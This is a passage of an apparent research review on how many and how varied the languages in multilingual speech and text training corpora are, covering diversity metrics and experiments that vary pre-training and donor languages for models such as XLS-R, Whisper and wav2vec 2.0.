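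The New Testament recordings are typologically much broader than parliamentary speech, but almost every recording has a single speaker, often a man, and all the speakers read the same book. For 38 per cent of the languages in the transcribed part of the collection, the only recording is a dramatised version with background music.

The corpus behind Meta's Omnilingual ASR is almost nine times as large. Keren and colleagues report 3.84 million hours in 1,239 identified languages, plus 460,000 hours on which nobody ran language identification. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the combined 4.3 million hours as covering "more than 1,600 languages", but they don't explain the difference. The higher number is close to the 1,690 languages in the transcribed data, some of which arrived only after pre-training had begun, so 1,239 is the safer figure for pre-training.

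The count of 1,239 languages does not show how the hours are divided among them. The public corpora that Keren and colleagues name probably supply well under a million hours, so most of the audio probably comes from an internal Meta collection that outsiders can't examine. Other large corpora are similarly closed. Google pre-trained its Universal Speech Model on 12 million hours of proprietary YouTube audio in about 300 languages. When Pratap and colleagues tried to compare their own system with it, they could not obtain the list of languages used in one of Google's main evaluations.

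Language counts also depend on what developers treat as a language, and their choices can change the count for the same audio by dozens. Keren and colleagues follow ISO 639-3, the international standard of language codes, which has more than 7,000 entries, about 150 of them for signed languages. Its code for the Malay group covers 36 other codes, including the one for Indonesian. Pratap and colleagues treated Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic letters as two languages for transcription. The 128 languages of XLS-R include three entries for Chinese, two varieties of Romansh, both written standards of Norwegian, and Latin and Sanskrit.

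Transcribed speech, which developers need for fine-tuning, is scarcer still. The transcribed part of VoxPopuli has 1,800 hours in 16 languages, and *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025) lists 543 hours for English but 2 for Lithuanian. *EuroSpeech* (2025) adds 50,500 hours from parliaments, giving 19 languages more than 1,000 transcribed hours each. This eases the shortage of data in Europe but adds few new kinds of language. FLEURS, a dataset made mainly for testing, covers far more languages. It contains readings of about 2,000 English sentences translated into 101 languages, with about 12 hours for each language but only 1,400 hours in total.

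### Web text

Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation, publishes a free archive of web pages. Versions of this archive filtered by other organisations have been a primary source of training data for many large language models. Common Crawl also publishes the share of pages in each language, using a program to detect each page's main language. These statistics count pages rather than the amount of text, and they describe the archive before filtering, which can change the proportions a great deal.

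Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* reports Common Crawl's page shares for a crawl from 2026. It lists 122 language codes that each have less than 0.1 per cent of the pages. Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, has 0.0127 per cent, and Amharic, with about 35 million, has 0.0046 per cent. Gujarati speakers are about 0.8 per cent of the world's population, some 60 times the language's share of pages. Eight codes, including those for Cherokee, Kashmiri and Swati, show 0.0000 per cent, which means fewer than one page in two million. The total of 1.7 billion speakers is less reliable than the page shares, because the program that generated the report found sourced speaker numbers for only seven of the 122 codes.

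Shares this small also depend heavily on the accuracy of the detection program. Suppose a language has 50 pages in every million, and the program mislabels one in 10,000 of the other pages as that language. That would add about 100 false pages to the 50 real ones, so two-thirds of the pages with that label would not be in the language. The same error rate would have a negligible effect on the counts for English or Spanish. A developer who counts languages by their labels would include this one, but a model trained on the pages would learn little about it.

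Keren and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kreutzer and colleagues, which found that mislabelled languages are common in large multilingual datasets. They list several ways this happens. A language may have one name in English and another among its speakers, so a compiler fails to find its code and invents a new one. A compiler may also confuse a spoken language with a signed language of a similar name, as with Hausa and Hausa Sign Language.

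Keren and colleagues then checked their own commissioned recordings by asking speakers hired through a different supplier whether samples were in the right language. They found wrong codes in 20 of 206 languages, and they name Arabic and Fula, a language group of West Africa, as especially difficult. They checked at most five audio files and ten transcripts per language, too few to give an error rate for the whole corpus. Mislabelling therefore occurs even when a company pays native speakers to make the recordings, a safeguard that web text lacks.

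Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) introduced a test of language identification on web pages in 109 languages, and the foundation's *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) lists language identification and multilingual data quality among its current work. Better identification will make the counts more reliable and may lower some of them.

### Measures of typological diversity

Researchers who want to go beyond counting languages have no agreed measure of diversity. Ploeger and colleagues surveyed 110 papers that claimed a "typologically diverse" set of languages and found no common definition of the term. Many papers did not justify the claim. Others cited the number of language families or a few chosen features, usually after the authors had picked the languages. European languages dominated the sets, and no language of the Americas appeared in more than 10 papers. The least spread-out set in the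 survey contained only English, French and Spanish.

Counting families is an imperfect substitute for measuring structure. In *A Principled Framework*, Ploeger and colleagues found that for 32 per cent of the languages in Grambank, the most similar language belonged to a different family. Within most of the large families, two languages shared fewer than 60 per cent of their feature values on average. These results are compatible with the strong family signal that Skirgård and colleagues found in the same database, because related languages can resemble one another more than chance would predict and still differ in many features.

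The survey recommends that authors report two numbers, and both apply to pre-training corpora as well. The first is the mean pairwise distance of a set of languages $L$,

$$\mathrm{MPD}(L) = \frac{1}{|L|(|L|-1)} \sum_{l \neq l'} \mathrm{dist}(l, l')$$

which is the average of the distances between every two languages in the set. The distances can come from URIEL, as in the survey, or from Grambank, as in the later framework. Grambank has many gaps, so the framework compares two languages only on the features recorded for both and then scales the result up. Otherwise, a poorly documented language would look close to every other language simply because few differences were on record.

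The survey puts Danish and Japanese 0.69 apart, so a corpus of only these two languages has a mean distance of 0.69. Norwegian is 0.22 from Danish. If it is as far from Japanese as Danish is, adding it lowers the mean to (0.69 + 0.69 + 0.22) ÷ 3 = 0.53. If Swedish is 0.22 from both Danish and Norwegian and 0.69 from Japanese, adding it as well lowers the mean over the six pairs to (3 × 0.69 + 3 × 0.22) ÷ 6 = 0.46. Doubling the number of languages from two to four therefore reduces the mean distance by a third.

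The fall can also be misleading, because a model trained on all four languages still has its Japanese data. The second recommended number, feature coverage (the share of possible feature values that a set includes), avoids this problem because adding languages can never lower it. Danish has definite articles and Japanese does not, so those two languages already cover both values of that feature, and adding Norwegian and Swedish leaves the figure unchanged. However, one language is enough to cover a value, so a set of 40 languages with articles and one without counts as fully covering that feature.

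The framework paper therefore adds a measure of balance, the entropy of each feature. For a yes-or-no feature it is

$$\mathcal{H}(f) = -\sum_{i \in \{0,1\}} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_1$ is the share of languages that have the feature and $p_0$ the share that don't. It is 1 when the set divides evenly and 0 when all the languages are alike. If four languages out of five have articles, the entropy is 0.72; if three do, it is 0.97.

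Using these measures, Ploeger and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 20 languages from Grambank. The 20 that appear most often in papers claiming diversity were slightly less diverse than 20 chosen at random, with a mean distance of 0.72 compared with 0.75. Choosing each language from a different family did no better than random choice. A procedure that starts with the most unusual language, then keeps adding the one with the greatest total distance from those already chosen, reached 0.86. A corpus builder could apply this procedure only to languages that have data.

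All of these measures count each language once, which suits the test sets Ploeger and colleagues designed them for but makes a pre-training corpus look more diverse than it is. In XLS-R, for example, about 19 of the 128 entries are tonal, which gives an entropy of about 0.6 for tone. Weighting each language by its hours of audio lowers this to about 0.05, because almost all the audio is in languages without a full tone system. The entropy of the mix used in training lies between these figures, since the sampling rule favours languages with little audio. Published audits rarely report a weighted figure, although calculating one takes only a list of hours and a typological database.

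### Diversity figures and model performance

Even a careful count of languages measures only the training data, not the model. These audits come closest to measuring performance when they show how the choice of test languages affects a model's average score.

Ploeger and colleagues regrouped the published results of XTREME-R by type of inflection. XTREME-R is a benchmark of ten tasks in 50 languages, which its makers describe as diverse. In every task, most of the languages that WALS classifies rely strongly on suffixes, and none relies strongly on prefixes. On one task, matching sentences with their translations, the text model XLM-R averaged 77.3 per cent over all languages. Weighting each type of inflection equally lowered the average to 64.9, but two of the types had only one language each, and a single score of 31.3 accounts for much of the fall. On some question-answering tasks the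 regrouped average was slightly higher. These results are better evidence of how few types of language the benchmark covers than of how inflection affects the models.

Another test used Taxi1500, a dataset in which models sort Bible verses into six topics, with results for 1,506 languages that also appear in Grambank. The larger version of XLM-R was right 59.7 per cent of the time on the 20 languages most common in papers claiming diversity, but only 10.1 per cent of the time over all 1,506. Random guessing would be right 17 per cent of the time if the topics were equally common. A test on only the 20 common languages would have suggested that the model worked, although it failed in most of the 1,506.

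This very large gap can't be attributed to typological narrowness. The 20 favoured languages are also among those with the most text on the web. XLM-R's pre-training covered only about a hundred languages, so most of the 1,506 were absent from it, whatever their structure. The XLS-R figures are similarly ambiguous. If a transcription system built on XLS-R did badly on Zulu, the cause could be that 56 hours is too little, or that hardly any of the other audio in the corpus is in a tonal language and none is in a language with clicks.

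## Experiments that vary the training languages of speech models

If models differ only in their pre-training audio, an experiment can separate the effect of having too little data in a language from the effect of having too few similar languages. Each comparison needs its own expensive pre-training run, so most researchers compare models that others have already released. These models usually differ in size, method or recordings as well as in language.

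### Dutch, English, 23 languages and no speech

An unusually well-controlled comparison comes from de Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?*, who used four wav2vec 2.0 models with the same architecture. They pre-trained one themselves on 831 hours of Dutch. The other three already existed. One had learned from 960 hours of English audiobooks, another from 100,000 hours of VoxPopuli in 23 languages (including about 4,500 hours of Dutch), and the last from 600 hours of everyday sounds other than speech. They fine-tuned all four on the same 78 hours of Dutch read aloud, then measured the word error rate (WER) on five sets of Dutch recordings, in per cent:

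| Pre-training audio | Read speech | Audiobooks | Short read sentences | Phone calls and news | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, 831 hours | 10.4 | 15.4 | 21.0 | 25.2 | 65.6 |
| 23 languages, 100,000 hours | 12.7 | 23.1 | 34.2 | 37.2 | 78.8 |
| English, 960 hours | 21.5 | 32.3 | 47.9 | 53.1 | 84.4 |
| No speech, 600 hours | 43.5 | 58.6 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 94.9 |

The Dutch and English models were pre-trained on about the same amount of audio, so the amount cannot explain why the English model made twice as many errors on read speech. On read speech, pre-training on English reduced errors relative to the non-speech model by about two-thirds as much as pre-training on Dutch did, and on conversation by just over a third as much. Much of what a model learns from one language therefore carries over to another, but a good deal does not, even after 78 hours of fine-tuning.

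The multilingual model was trained on over five times as much Dutch as the Dutch model but did worse on every test. Dutch made up less than 5 per cent of its training audio, and a fairly small model may not have had the capacity to learn 23 languages equally well. Its Dutch training data was also parliamentary speech, which differs from most of the test recordings.

Recording style is the main confound. The Dutch model got 537 of its 831 hours from the Spoken Dutch Corpus, which also supplied the fine-tuning audio and the read-speech test. De Heer Kloots and colleagues do not say that they kept the test recordings out of pre-training, so the 10.4 per cent may overstate the model's performance. The Dutch model also leads on the conversation test and on the phone calls and news, neither of which comes from its pre-training sources. But its pre-training audio included conversations and news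 reports, while the English model's consisted only of audiobooks, and de Heer Kloots and colleagues think that style explains part of the lead on conversation.

Dutch, like English, is well-resourced, and the two languages are closely related and share many sounds. The experiment shows that the choice of pre-training language matters even when the languages are typologically similar, but not how the effect grows with typological distance.

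De Heer Kloots and colleagues looked for the difference inside the representations of the same four models. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's representations, to identify which of 37 Dutch speech sounds a stretch of audio contained. They also ran a test that requires no training, called ABX, which checks whether a model represents a sound (X) as closer to another example of the same sound (A) than to an example of a different sound (B). The Dutch model had a clear advantage with the probes but a much smaller one in the ABX test. They explain this by saying that information specific to Dutch sounds occupies a small part of the representation, which a trained classifier can find but a comparison of overall distances mostly misses. Researchers who use only such distances could wrongly conclude that the pre-training language makes no difference.

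The gap was wider for words than for sounds, and it appeared with or without training. De Heer Kloots and colleagues tested how well each model grouped recordings of 50 common Dutch words by word. The Dutch model did best, and the multilingual model did better than the English one. The differences arose in the Transformer. All the models were about equally good at the output of the first network, which only turns the sound wave into vectors. The results support the idea that pre-training tunes a model to its training languages, at least for vocabulary and for sounds such as the Dutch front rounded vowels, which English lacks.

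### From one language to many

The case for pre-training on many languages goes back to XLSR-53, the predecessor of XLS-R, which learned from 56,000 hours of speech in 53 languages. *Comparison of Multilingual Self-Supervised and Weakly-Supervised Speech Pre-Training* (Rouditchenko, Khurana and colleagues, 2023) reports that XLSR-53's multilingual pre-training usually beat pre-training on a single language, especially for languages with less data.

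Wiesner, Raj and Khudanpur (2021), in *Injecting Text and Cross-Lingual Supervision in Few-Shot Learning from Self-Supervised Models*, compared XLSR-53 with three other released models. They fine-tuned each on telephone conversations in Pashto, Haitian Creole and Georgian. These are the word error rates, averaged over the three languages, for different amounts of transcribed speech:

| Pre-training audio | 15 minutes | 10 hours | About 80 hours |
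|---|---|---|---|
| English audiobooks, 60,000 hours | 83.9 | 50.4 | 42.2 |
| English with talks and phone calls, 63,000 hours | 84.8 | 49.1 | 41.5 |
| VoxPopuli, 100,000 hours | 81.0 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| XLSR-53, 56,000 hours | 77.4 | 45.3 | 39.0 |

XLSR-53 was pre-trained on the least audio and made the fewest errors, so the amount of audio does not explain its lead. But that audio included telephone speech, the kind used in the test, in all three test languages. The result therefore does not separate the benefit of pre-training on many languages from that of pre-training on telephone speech in the test languages.

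The comparison between VoxPopuli and English audiobooks is more informative, since neither set contains the test languages or telephone calls. With ten hours of transcripts, training on VoxPopuli instead of English audiobooks lowered the error rate by 2.6 points for Georgian, whose language family is missing from VoxPopuli, and by 2.3 points for Haitian Creole, which takes most of its vocabulary from French, one of VoxPopuli's larger languages. Kinship with the training languages does not seem to explain this gain. It may come from training on a wider range of sounds or from VoxPopuli's additional 40,000 hours of audio.

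The choice of pre-training audio mattered less as fine-tuning data grew, with the gap between XLSR-53 and the English audiobook model falling from 6.5 points to 3.2. With only 15 minutes of transcripts, Wiesner and colleagues gained much more than this choice offered by first training an output layer on XLSR-53's representations to recognise a shared set of speech sounds. This training used transcribed recordings from 21 other languages and lowered the average error rate from 77.4 to 60.2 per cent.

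Gupta, Chadha and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison in *CLSRIL-23*. They pre-trained one model on 4,564 hours of Hindi and another on 9,768 hours in 23 languages spoken in India, including the same Hindi. The multilingual model did better on all four languages tested. The word error rate fell from 26.2 to 24.7 per cent in Hindi and from 30.1 to 26.3 per cent in Tamil. But the multilingual model was also trained on more than twice as much audio, including 543 hours of Tamil, so the number of languages was not the only difference between the models.

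Rouditchenko and colleagues used two large released models, XLS-R and OpenAI's Whisper, to study what predicts success in a new language. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio in 99 languages, nearly two-thirds of it English. The researchers fine-tuned both models on 31 languages from FLEURS, with about 12 hours of audio per language. Of these languages, 18 were in the pre-training data of both models and 13 were in the pre-training data of neither.

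For the 18 languages in pre-training, the ratio of the two models' hours of speech in a language largely predicted which would make fewer errors. On the fitted line, the smaller of the two main Whisper models makes fewer errors than XLS-R in languages where it has at least 3.5 times as many hours. XLS-R makes fewer errors than the medium-sized Whisper, which has more than twice as many parameters as XLS-R, where XLS-R has at least 9.2 times as many hours. Whisper had 23,446 hours of Mandarin against 90 for XLS-R, and the smaller Whisper's character error rate (CER) was 9.6 per cent against 20.3 for XLS-R. For Burmese, XLS-R had 33 hours and Whisper about six minutes, and XLS-R's CER was 11.6 per cent against 27.6 for the medium-sized Whisper.

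On the 13 languages absent from both models' pre-training, XLS-R averaged a character error rate of 10.5 per cent and medium-sized Whisper 12.6. Rouditchenko and colleagues attribute XLS-R's lead to the hours of pre-training speech it had from the same language family. XLS-R had about 1,500 hours of Atlantic-Congo languages, the branch of Niger-Congo that includes Zulu and Yoruba, while Whisper had 5.4. XLS-R did better on all eight Atlantic-Congo languages in the test, and Whisper did better on two of the three Indo-European ones, Asturian and the Portuguese-based creole Kabuverdianu.

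This evidence for relatedness is weaker than it first appears. Most of the 13 languages come from one family, so the family comparison rests on only a few observations. XLS-R also did better than Whisper on Oromo, an Afro-Asiatic language of Ethiopia and Kenya, but nearly all of its Afro-Asiatic audio is Maltese, a distant relative. It did better on Luo too, although neither model had any audio from Luo's family. Rouditchenko and colleagues attribute this to a similarity between that family and Atlantic-Congo. Alternatively, self-supervised models may adapt better to a new language when given 12 hours of transcripts, which would explain every result except the two where Whisper did better.

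Such effects can be hard to detect outside the Indo-European family. *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Pre-trained wav2vec2-based Models* (2025) compared four multilingual models. On Indo-European languages, XLS-R had the lowest average CER, 6.1 per cent, and the models differed significantly. On other languages, it ranked third with an average of 29.2 per cent, but scores varied so much from language to language that the differences between models were not significant.

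### Models pre-trained on African speech

Several groups have pre-trained speech models only or mainly on African languages. Caubrière and Gauthier (2024), in *Africa-Centric Self-Supervised Pre-Training*, collected nearly 60,000 hours of broadcasts in 21 sub-Saharan languages and varieties and used them to pre-train a HuBERT model. On the 20 African languages in FLEURS, it reached an average CER of 13.8 per cent. The best baseline published with FLEURS scored 13.6, with over six times as many parameters and seven times as much pre-training data, mostly from outside Africa. Caubrière and Gauthier got the 13.8 per cent result by first fine-tuning the model on all 20 languages together. Fine-tuning on each language separately gave 15.8.

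The models in that comparison differ in both size and amount of training data. In *Scaling HuBERT for African Languages* (2025), the same researchers, Caubrière and Gauthier, removed the difference in size by pre-training a larger model, with as many parameters as XLS-R, on the same African audio. Its average CER was 10.5 per cent, compared with 10.8 per cent for XLS-R, which was pre-trained on seven times as much audio.

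The average combines three different results. On the five test languages included in its pre-training, the African model averaged 8.8 per cent against 9.8 for XLS-R, with the largest gains in Hausa and Swahili, which have the most audio. On Afrikaans, which descends from Dutch, XLS-R was much better (9.1 against 13.0), as expected of a model pre-trained on tens of thousands of hours of Germanic languages. The eight languages absent from both models' pre-training, such as Xhosa, Igbo and Oromo, are the fairest test of transfer. On these, the African model averaged 10.9 per cent and XLS-R 11.2.

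An hour of African speech therefore seems to help more with other African languages than an hour of mostly European speech. How much more is hard to say, because returns to audio diminish and the two models use different pre-training methods, so the tie between 60,000 hours and 436,000 does not show that African speech is seven times as useful.

*AfriHuBERT* (Alabi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares two models of the same size trained with the same method. One is an earlier HuBERT model trained on 90,000 hours of speech in 147 languages, 16 of them African. The other, by Caubrière and Gauthier, was trained only on African languages. On African languages, the first had a word error rate (WER) of 52.1 per cent and the second 56.2 per cent, though the Africa-only model was better at identifying which language a recording is in. Its higher WER may be partly because its training audio lacks variety,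 since Swahili, Hausa and Kinyarwanda make up over half of it.

Alabi and colleagues then combined the approaches by continuing to pre-train the 147-language model on 10,000 hours of speech from 1,226 African languages, much of it religious recordings. The word error rate on African languages fell from 52.1 to 48.7 per cent, but performance on English, French, Portuguese and Arabic got somewhat worse. Luo improved even though it was new to the training data and had only a few hours of speech. The overall improvement was larger with only ten minutes of transcribed audio per language, where the rate fell from 73.0 to 65.7 per cent. Because the continued pre-training added hours, languages and exposure to the test languages together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

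### Donor languages with the hours fixed

A donor language supplies recordings that supplement those of an under-resourced target language. Experiments that vary the donor come closest to isolating the effect of its relatedness to the target, because a researcher can swap one donor for another while keeping the hours of recordings the same.

In *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, Ullah, Ragano and Hines (2023) used 25 hours of American English to stand in for an under-resourced language, and added 75 hours of other audio before pre-training a model. Adding Mandarin or African-accented English slightly improved the recognition of speech sounds. Adding copies of the original recordings with shifted pitch and background noise improved it by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 5.6 points for 75 hours of new American English. The set-up favours the altered copies, because they keep the speakers and accent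 of the original recordings, which resemble the test set, while the Mandarin came from a different collection. The model was also much smaller than wav2vec 2.0.

San, Paraskevopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting positive transfer for improved low-resource speech recognition using acoustic pseudo-tokens*, ran the most careful experiment of this kind. Their target was Punjabi. They continued the pre-training of XLS-R on ten hours of Punjabi plus 60 hours of one donor, drawn from a collection of read speech recorded under similar conditions, and fine-tuned every version on the same hour of transcribed Punjabi. With Punjabi alone, ten hours gave a WER of 25.0 per cent and 70 hours gave 22.2. Each donor result below is the median of three runs:

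| Donor (60 hours) | WER |
|---|---|
| Hindi | 23.5 |
| Urdu | 24.4 |
| Gujarati | 24.4 |
| Marathi | 24.6 |
| Odia | 25.0 |
| Tamil | 25.1 |
| Malayalam | 25.1 |
| Bengali | 25.2 |

Hindi gave just over half the benefit of 60 more hours of Punjabi. The other languages that sound similar to Punjabi helped less. Tamil and Malayalam, which belong to the unrelated Dravidian family, gave no benefit, and neither did Bengali or Odia, which are related to Punjabi. Repeated runs with different recordings from the same donor language varied by at most 0.4 points, so the ranking is not due to the choice of recordings.

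San and colleagues also wanted to choose a donor without running the experiment for every candidate. Their measure, the Acoustic Token Distribution Similarity, compares how often short sequences of sounds occur in two languages. They take XLS-R's representations of the target language, sort them into clusters of similar sounds, and join clusters that often follow one another into longer units. They then count how often each unit occurs in both languages, which gives two lists of counts, $x$ and $y$, and calculate

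$$\mathrm{sim}(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

which is the cosine similarity that wav2vec 2.0 uses in its loss. Suppose there are only three units, and the target has them 6, 3 and 1 times. A donor with counts of 5, 4 and 1 scores 0.98, and a donor with counts of 1, 2 and 7 scores 0.38.

The measure correlated at 0.89 with the improvement in Punjabi. Typological distances from lang2vec correlated less well: 0.83 for its combined features, 0.79 for syntax, 0.48 for genealogy and −0.31 for phonology, which ought to matter most for speech. San and colleagues attribute the phonology result to gaps in the database, where filled-in values made Marathi and Punjabi look phonologically identical. They also cite *Cross-lingual Transfer for Speech Processing using Acoustic Language Similarity* (2021), in which genealogical and geographic closeness was associated with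 better speech recognition but phonological similarity in the databases was not. However, the correlation is based on only eight donor languages and one target, and its 24 runs are not independent.

The measure also identified the better of two donors for each of three other targets: Spanish over Portuguese for Galician, Malay over Indonesian for Iban, and Sesotho over Sepedi for Setswana. Spanish was more similar to Galician by this measure, even though Portuguese is the closer relative, descended from the same medieval language. Almost all Galician speakers also speak Spanish, and San and colleagues suggest that long contact between languages can make one a good donor for the other.

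Even a poor donor language contains some useful recordings. Mitsumori, Kashiwagi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Data Selection Using Clip-level Acoustic Similarity*, applied the measure to individual clips. Adding all 20,000 clips of Malayalam or Bengali made Punjabi recognition worse than adding none, but adding the 4,000 clips most similar to Punjabi made it better. With Malayalam, the WER was 28.0 per cent for 4,000 selected clips and 29.0 per cent for 4,000 random ones. With Hindi, keeping only 12,000 clips gave the best result. Acoustic similarity may therefore be a better guide than the language label when choosing training recordings.

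### Related languages in fine-tuning

Other researchers vary the transcribed speech used in fine-tuning and keep pre-training fixed. In *Evaluating the Effect of Linguistic Relatedness on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Florian, Amol and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four large models first on a helper language and then on the target. For Kalenjin, spoken in Kenya, the helpers were two related languages, Dholuo and Maasai, and two unrelated ones, Kikuyu and Somali. With no Kalenjin data, fine-tuning on a helper sometimes improved on the original model, but the related helpers seldom did better than the unrelated ones. After one hour of Kalenjin, the smaller Whisper model had a word error rate of 81.1 per cent without a helper and between 80.3 and 81.5 per cent with one. The best helper was the unrelated Kikuyu.

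Florian and colleagues conclude that relatedness brings no meaningful benefit once an hour of target data is available. However, they treat differences of up to five points as practically equivalent, so they would count the largest gain that San and colleagues got from a donor, 1.5 points when Hindi was the donor for Punjabi, as no benefit. The two results are compatible, since relatedness may help a little, but less than an extra hour or two of the target language would.

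Relatedness matters more when there is no target-language data. Dhasmana, Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *DonorRank*, fine-tuned a model on up to seven hours of one donor language and tested it directly on another, for 20 languages of India and 19 of Africa. For Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, the best donor was Amharic, which is related and shares its script. They also trained a ranking program to predict the best donor from linguistic features and from properties of the data, such as hours and shared vocabulary. On the Indian languages, the donors ranked best by the program gave an average CER of 30.8 per cent, against 47.0 per cent for the closest relatives. They take this as evidence that the closest relative is not always the best donor.

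Most of that gap comes from four targets for which the closest relative gave an error rate of nearly 100 per cent. In each case the relative was Awadhi, Haryanvi or Bhili, which had less than 15 minutes of training audio. Without those four targets, the average error rate is 31.9 per cent for the closest relative and 32.1 for the ranking program. The program's advantage therefore comes largely from avoiding donors with almost no data. In the African results, the lang2vec genealogy data wrongly made Ewe the closest relative of Soga, although both Soga and Luganda, another language in the set, are Bantu languages and Ewe is not. The program chose Shona, also Bantu, and the error rate fell from 51.8 to 30.7 per cent. A related donor did help Soga, but the database had misidentified its closest relative.

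### Separating amount from relatedness

The effect of the amount of pre-training speech is clearest for the target language itself. Without continued pre-training, XLS-R's WER after fine-tuning was 30.8 per cent in Punjabi and 20.8 per cent in Setswana. Continued pre-training on ten hours of untranscribed speech in the target language lowered WER by 5.8 points in Punjabi and 8.2 in Setswana, more than any donor language did. Another sixty hours of Punjabi lowered it by only 2.8 points more. San and colleagues varied only the speech used for continued pre-training in these comparisons.

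When donor languages have equal hours of training data, relatedness, or at least similarity of sound, explains the differences between them. These differences are real but small, and they shrink as data in the target language grows. They matter most to communities with no recordings they can use for training.

The advantages of XLSR-53, of XLS-R over Whisper, and of the African models can't be divided in this way. In each case the better model had more audio in the test languages or their relatives, more suitable recordings, or a different training method. The Dutch experiment rules out total hours as the explanation for its largest gap, but it can't separate the effect of the language from that of the recording style.

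None of these experiments isolates the effect of language type. Hindi resembles Punjabi in grammar, sounds and vocabulary, and the two are spoken in neighbouring regions, so we cannot tell which of these similarities made Hindi a good donor. Bengali shares Punjabi's subject-object-verb order and language family, but it helped no more than Tamil did. To test narrowness directly, researchers would have to pre-train two models from scratch on equal hours of speech, one on forty closely related languages and the other on forty languages of many types, and then fine-tune both on languages absent from both training sets. They would also have to match the recording style and include test languages from types that only the broader set covers, such as languages with clicks. Pre-training a self-supervised model on the scale of XLS-R takes more than a hundred graphics processors, which may be why researchers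 have mostly adapted existing models.

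## Experiments that vary the training languages of text models

Small text models take little compute to train, so researchers have run controlled experiments on them that are still rare for speech models. Some researchers train a separate model for each language on comparable text to test whether certain languages are inherently harder to model or the standard methods merely suit them badly, a question Bender left open. Others vary the mix of languages in a single model's training data.

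### Inflection and prediction

The surprisal of a text is a model's total next-token loss on it, measured in bits (using base-2 instead of natural logarithms), so a token predicted with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit. Researchers often divide the total by the number of characters, but this is misleading when comparing languages. Czech *puč* and German *Putsch* are the same word in three and six letters, so if each has a surprisal of 12 bits, German looks twice as easy per letter.

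Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018), in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, got round this by using translations. They trained one model for each of 21 languages on the same European Parliament speeches, and divided the surprisal of each text by the length of its English version. They also counted each language's inflectional categories, finding 6 for English and 198 for Finnish. A neural network that predicted one character at a time needed 0.85 bits per English character for English, 1.05 for Finnish and 1.09 for Hungarian. The rank correlation between inflection and difficulty was 0.59.

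Cotterell and colleagues then replaced every word with its dictionary form, so that "talked" became "talk", and trained the models again. The correlation disappeared (−0.13, not significant), and Finnish, at 0.79 bits, became slightly easier than English, at 0.83. So the endings caused the difference, but they could not say why. Endings may carry extra information that no model could predict. Or they may follow a predictable pattern that the models failed to learn, as when a verb repeats the number of its subject.

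The 21 languages were all European. Gerz, Vulić and colleagues (2018), in *On the Relation between Linguistic Typology and (Limitations of) Multilingual Language Modeling*, used 50 languages, with 40,000 Wikipedia sentences in each, and models that predicted whole words. They reported perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. These are the averages for their best model, by the way in which languages build words:

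| Type | How words carry grammar | Examples | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating | Mostly separate words | Vietnamese, Thai | 326 |
| Fusional | One ending can express several categories | Italian, Russian | 618 |
| Introflexive | Vowels change inside the root | Hebrew, Arabic | 1,386 |
| Agglutinative | A chain of endings, each with one meaning | Turkish, Finnish | 1,727 |

The best single predictor of perplexity was the ratio of distinct words to total words in a text (a correlation of 0.83). A text with many different word forms gives the model few examples of each, the same problem Bender described in n-gram models.

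The gaps look enormous partly because perplexity is exponential and partly because a Finnish word carries more information than an English one. Finnish had a perplexity of 2,236, or about 11.1 bits per word, and English had 371, or about 8.5. But the English test sentences averaged 20 words and the Finnish ones 15, so a sentence took about 169 bits in English and 166 in Finnish. This rough calculation favours Finnish, because the sentences were not translations and the models did not have to spell out words missing from the training text, which were far more common in Finnish. Still, most of the sixfold gap comes from measuring per word. Gerz and colleagues warn that absolute perplexities are not directly comparable across languages.

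### Word pieces

Most language models now predict pieces of words. The usual method for choosing them, byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts from single characters or bytes. It finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. With English text it might join *t* and *h*, and later *th* and *e*. Common words end up as one token, and rare words remain split into several.

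Several of the researchers behind the 2018 study of parliamentary speeches returned to the question with better-tuned models. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, added 106 Bibles in 62 languages, for a total of 69 languages. They assumed that the surprisal $y_{ij}$ of sentence $i$ in language $j$ was

$$y_{ij} = n_i \cdot \exp(d_j) \cdot \exp(\epsilon_{ij})$$

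where $n_i$ is the amount of information in the sentence, whatever the language, $d_j$ is the difficulty of the language, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is noise. A language with a difficulty of 0.1 needs about 10.5 per cent more bits than one with a difficulty of 0 to say the same thing.

The link with inflection did not reappear. On the parliamentary speeches, inflection's correlation with difficulty was only about 0.1 and not significant, and Finnish had become much easier to model. Among the Bibles, neither word order nor a preference for prefixes or suffixes made a significant difference. The number of distinct words in the training text predicted difficulty for models that used BPE, and the length of the text in characters predicted it for models that read single characters. However, the number of distinct words correlates with inflection (0.69 on the parliamentary data), and Mielke and colleagues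 concede that the original claim may be true.

The differences in difficulty were also fairly small, with a standard deviation across the Bibles of 0.076 with BPE, or about 8 per cent in bits. Among the 11 German Bibles alone it was about 0.05, so a good part of the apparent difference between languages may come from the translators.

In *Morphology Matters*, Park, Steimel and colleagues (2020) compared ways of splitting words. They trained models on the same 16,926 verses from each of 145 Bibles in 92 languages, including highly inflected ones such as Inuktitut and Yup'ik. Besides BPE and single characters, they tried Morfessor, a program that learns to split words into likely roots and endings. In the Turkish word *Yuhannanın* ("John's"), Morfessor separates the name *Yuhanna* from the ending *-nın*, while BPE splits the name in two. The correlation between the number of distinct words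 and surprisal was 0.80 with BPE, 0.50 with Morfessor and 0.19 with single characters. Morfessor gave better results than BPE in 66 of the 92 languages. They also tested hand-written splitting rules in seven languages, and these gave the best results in all seven.

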